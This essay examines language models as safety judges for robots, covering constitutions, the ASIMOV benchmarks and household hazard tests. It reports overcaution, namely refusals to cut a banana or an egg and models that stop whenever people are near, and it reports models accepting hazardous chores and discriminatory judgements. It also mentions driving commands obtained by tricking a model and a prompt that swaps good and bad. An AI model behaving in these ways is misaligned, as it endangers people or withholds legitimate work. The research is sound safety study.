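Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people collapsing and others running for help. If asked what a delivery robot should do about a patient lying on a hospital floor, a model would almost certainly answer that the robot should stop and call a nurse. Designers would not have to list that case in advance, or program the robot to hand over a knife handle first. Some researchers therefore propose letting a language model control a robot, or at least advise it. The robot might then have some of the courier's common sense in situations its instructions don't cover, and come closer to what Wallach and Allen call functional morality.

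Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this idea in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They use "semantic safety" to mean the many common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy. They recall the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build these laws into a robot because "they are in English", an obstacle that language models have since removed.

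### Where a written rule can go

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language for how a robot should behave. Designers can use it in the prompt, in a separate check or in training.

The easiest place to put written rules is the prompt. The designers put the rules before every request to the model that plans the robot's actions, so the model processes them along with the task and the camera image. A hospital could add a rule and have it take effect the same day. But if the model misinterprets the scene when planning, it will probably also misinterpret it when applying the rules.

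A second model separately checks the proposed action against the rules, using the image as context. In Sermanet and colleagues' version, it also outputs a reason, the relevant rule and a suggested correction. When the proposed action was to leave a kitchen with the stove on, for example, the suggested correction was to turn the stove off first. The check takes extra time, but the robot no longer depends on a single answer.

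Engineers can also train a model to reason from rules. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, did this for rules about a robot's body, such as a limit on what it can lift. They wrote 200 examples in which the model lists every object in a picture and marks whether the robot may handle each one before it answers. Further training penalised the model for choosing a forbidden object. The trained model broke fewer rules than any of the major models they compared it with, and its written reasoning was half as long. Changing what a model has learned this way takes more training, whereas anyone can edit a prompt.

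### Edited photographs and hospital records

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models' judgements about such situations match people's. Because dangerous scenes, such as a toddler next to a running chainsaw, can't be staged safely, they used models to generate them.

The process began with ordinary pictures of robots and people doing everyday jobs in homes and offices. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator drew the new scene. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each context. For example, grasping the chainsaw to cut off a table leg might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing away dinner.

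A second part of the benchmark comes from American hospital records of injuries, which typically describe an accident in one line. Gemini turned cases from 2023 into scenarios told by the person about to get hurt. In one, a 68-year-old woman fetches a chair to reach the top shelf of her closet, and the model being tested has to judge an instruction to stand on the very edge of the chair.

The researchers noticed that a model could often judge an instruction without the picture. So they photographed some scenes themselves and wrote instructions such as "Place finger under this", which is harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is. Other questions pose dilemmas, many of them from science fiction.

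The full collection has 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them. The researchers measured agreement against those labels.

### Rules from accidents that never happened

Along with each dangerous scene, Gemini generated a rule that would prevent the harm, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". This produced thousands of rules. The most successful method of combining them into a constitution was to go through the list and add a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

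One constitution generated this way requires the robot to seek assistance if a situation becomes unsafe, and to "prioritize the safety and well-being of others over the completion of my goals". Those two rules would give the hospital cart a reason to call a nurse, while a penalty on side effects or a worst-case planner would not. The same constitution also requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions", which would keep the cart from ever leaving the pharmacy if it followed the rule literally.

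Sermanet and colleagues tried to find flaws in written rules automatically. A language model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so an amendment allows the robot to minimise harm instead.

This process produces another list of qualifications like McCarthy's, with a machine supplying exceptions such as leaks and sea monsters. One constitution of 128 rules grew over ten rounds from about 12,500 characters to 298,000, roughly the length of a short novel. A robot that had to process all of it before each action would be slow, and few hospital managers would read it.

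### Agreement with people

The researchers compared 339 constitutions. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether an instruction violated the constitution it was given or, if it had none, whether the instruction was undesirable. They repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey any constitution it had. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal agreement | Agreement with good and bad swapped |
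|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. Without a constitution the average is 58.6%, so the rules appear to add almost 26 points. Most of that gain comes from the swapped condition, in which the prompt tells the model to give wrong answers and a model without a constitution has no rules against doing so.

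In the normal condition, the gain is only 4.1 points. Even that may be overstated, because the researchers picked the winner from 339 candidates by its score on these questions. They acknowledge that the model without rules also had to answer a vaguer question. The unamended set of 32 rules did worse than no rules.

Written rules therefore helped little when the robot's model was working normally. Gemini already had most of the knowledge, and a short appeal to what a good person would do drew on it as well as a book-length constitution did. The longer constitutions helped mainly when someone had tampered with the model's values.

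Sermanet and colleagues give other reasons to write rules down. Small models that run on a robot may contain less knowledge about safety than large ones. People can also read the rules, argue about them and adapt them to the place where a robot works. For example, a factory may want its robots to freeze whenever a person is near, but that rule would make a hospital robot useless.

### A fragile banana

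The researchers also tried the check on live video. A person pointed a camera at a table and asked the model to "use the tool that is on the left on whatever is on the board". The tool was a knife. The model found no violation when a banana lay on the board, but when the person put a hand there, it refused and suggested removing the hand.

In another session, the model refused to let anyone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, which shows that interpreting a written rule still takes common sense. It also refused to cut an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The researchers don't count the egg as a clear mistake, since people disagree about eating animals, but a kitchen robot that refused to crack eggs would annoy most owners.

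Attackers can also try to trick a robot into causing harm. Sermanet and colleagues took seven dangerous driving commands, such as hitting a pedestrian or plunging off a bridge, that an earlier study had obtained by tricking a model. They gave each command to a second model with pictures of the road. Without a constitution, the second model caught five of the seven commands with no special prompting, and all seven with a prompt that required step-by-step reasoning and emphasized that the situation was real. Checking an action twice clearly helps, but seven successes in seven attempts are still consistent with a true miss rate as high as 35%.

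### Judging, noticing and acting

To avoid a hazard in this way, a robot has to notice the situation through its own sensors, judge correctly whether it is dangerous, and act before somebody gets hurt. A model that answers perfectly when given a written description of a patient on the floor has shown only that it can judge. In the hospital, the robot would have to detect the patient itself.

The original ASIMOV benchmark mostly measures judgement, because the text states the context and the proposed action. Its hand-made photographs also require the model to notice something, but there is no time limit. ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal and colleagues released six months later, separates these abilities better. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 pictures, each picture paired with a limit on what the robot can handle. The researchers generated the videos with AI, and five people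 labelled each video.

| Task | Ability tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likely injury from text | Judging | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Predict from text how an action changes the risk | Judging | 74% for the best model |
| Point only to objects the robot can safely handle | Noticing and judging | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |
| Name the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury in a video | Noticing and timing | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

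The models identified what could go wrong more reliably than they judged whether a particular action would help. They were also worse at recognising risks in video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

Even the timing task is easier than acting, because the model sees the whole clip, including the accident, before identifying when somebody should have stepped in. A robot has to decide without knowing what will happen. Gemini's average error was 0.75 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover 1.2 metres.

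Models broke fewer rules when they reasoned more, and this was especially true of small models. But reasoning takes time, and designers would choose small models for their speed. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury.

### The robot models of 2026

Those figures date from September 2025, and newer models do much better on some of the same abilities. Graesser and Xu reported in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (April 2026) that Google's models for robots perceived injury risks better than the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video.

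Google released the next version on 30 July. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a model that plans a task and passes the movements to a second model. It can also call any function a developer defines, so a hospital could in principle give it one for calling a nurse. They report that it stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes only when the area is clear. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for a company that sells AI agents, gives these figures from Google's own tests:

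| Model | Following safety instructions | Responding to a person within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

This is a large improvement in under four months. Google had introduced version 1.6 in April as its safest robotics model yet, but it did worse on these tests than two models not built specifically for robots. When a company calls its latest model its safest, buyers learn little about how safe the model is.

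The proximity test measures whether ER 2 notices a person more than whether a robot can react in time. Utomo reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts only one image per second. The factory arm in the earlier calculation needed 1.84 metres to stop safely with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. Waiting up to a second longer for the next image could raise that to about 4.4 metres, so a robot that first reacted when a person was 1 metre away would react much too late.

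Hansen and Xu also report an average error of 0.96 seconds in identifying when something happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. That is accurate enough for many chores, but a person can touch a hot pan in less time.

Google's newest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to measuring action. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four things the test covers: refusing tasks that break the robot's limits, stopping for a hardware fault or a person who is too close, keeping the robot from attempting tasks it probably cannot do, and asking people for help when something is unclear. According to Utomo, the launch announcement leaves the scores to a separate safety report.

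### What else models learn from people

Human writing contains prejudice and cruelty as well as common sense. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested whether the prejudice and cruelty carry over when a language model directs a robot. Its discrimination tasks covered how close a robot should stand to different people, what facial expression it should show them, and how it should behave in rescues and home assistance. Other tasks tested whether models would judge harmful instructions acceptable. The paper concludes that robots directed this way could discriminate, hurt people and break the law.

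The tasks measure judgement, since the model works from a description and no robot moves. Failures on them are more worrying because better cameras and faster computers would not help. A robot's perception can also be discriminatory. The paper cites an earlier finding that an existing robotics algorithm identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of other people. If a robot's protective stop relied on such an algorithm, it would protect Black people less than others.

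Models have also accepted dangerous household tasks. SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test in a simulated home, has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks. One such task was to put bread on the stove and turn the stove on. These systems are now old, so the 10% figure does not measure how current models behave.

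### Hazards in the middle of a chore

An ordinary request can also become dangerous while the robot is carrying it out. IS-Bench, published in 2025, tests this with 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 safety risks. *EMBGuard* (2026) explains that the benchmark checks some conditions before the robot takes an action and others after it finishes the chore. For instance, a robot should make sure the burner is off before wiping a stove, and should leave it off after cooking. Checking only the final state would miss a robot that wiped a hot burner and then turned it off.

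The tested agents lacked this kind of awareness, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Prompting them to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer chores. The same survey describes AGENTSAFE, another simulated test, in which even models that were good at perceiving hazards refused almost no dangerous instructions, so the weakness in that test was a failure to act on the hazards they noticed.

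*CAPSafe* (2026) gives the model a structured description of the home, so the test does not depend on perception. It compares judgements about single actions with the execution of whole plans. Long chores remained difficult to complete safely, especially when the hazards were severe, so poor perception cannot fully explain the failures. On average, 67% of the unsafe tasks involved hazards only during the work, 19% only afterwards, and 14% both.

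*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) addresses the same problem with a benchmark that uses pictures. It has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a longer sequence. A model can pass a yes-or-no test without understanding the hazard or choosing a safe action, so the benchmark tests both.

People chose the hazards in all these household tests. CAPSafe uses 41 causes of harm and acknowledges that it may omit rare ones. A good score therefore shows that a model can apply its knowledge to recognisable dangers. How it would handle something its testers never imagined is still a guess, though a better-founded one than for a cart with five labels.

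### Speed limits and stop buttons underneath

The main advantage of a language model is its breadth. It can connect a person on the floor, a hospital and a telephone without a rule that mentions all three. But designers cannot easily predict its answers. It may permit an action with one banana and forbid the same action with the next, and a small change to the scene or the prompt can change its decision.

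Too much caution is also a problem. *LEASH* (2026) reports that some models became overly cautious when people were present around physical robots, an unexpected difference from simulation. A care robot that stopped whenever its patient entered the room could not provide care. The paper proposes a separate layer with checks on the task, on each action, and before the robot commits to an action. The layer works with nearly any robot design, but a model makes its decisions, so it can also be wrong.

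Safety engineers need a figure for how often a protective function fails. Jindal and colleagues note that language models have yet to meet the reliability levels set by two standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1. Under ISO 13849-1, performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing that through testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. After each change to the model or its prompt, engineers would have to ask whether the earlier hours still counted. They can calculate the reliability of a simple stop circuit from the known failure rates of its parts, but they have no comparable method for a language model.

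*ARC* (2026) makes a related objection to ASIMOV-Agentic, that it examines how a model behaves under test conditions but does not certify a whole robot or establish what that robot may do at a particular site. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use ER 2 for safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transportation. This seems to exclude both the hospital cart and a robotaxi.

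For these reasons, many designers keep conventional limits underneath the language model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Google's approach as a combination of traditional physical safety measures and AI safety. In a sensible version of this design, the model can slow the robot, stop it or send for help, but it cannot raise the speed limit or switch off the scanner. The cart would then still brake for anything the scanner detected, even if the model wrongly concluded that the corridor was clear, and a mistaken call for help would take only a minute of a nurse's time.

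A robot arm that slowly hands somebody a knife blade-first may stay within every limit on distance, speed and force, so preventing an injury depends on the language model's judgement. Until designers can show that this judgement is reliable enough, they can keep sharp knives out of the robot's reach.
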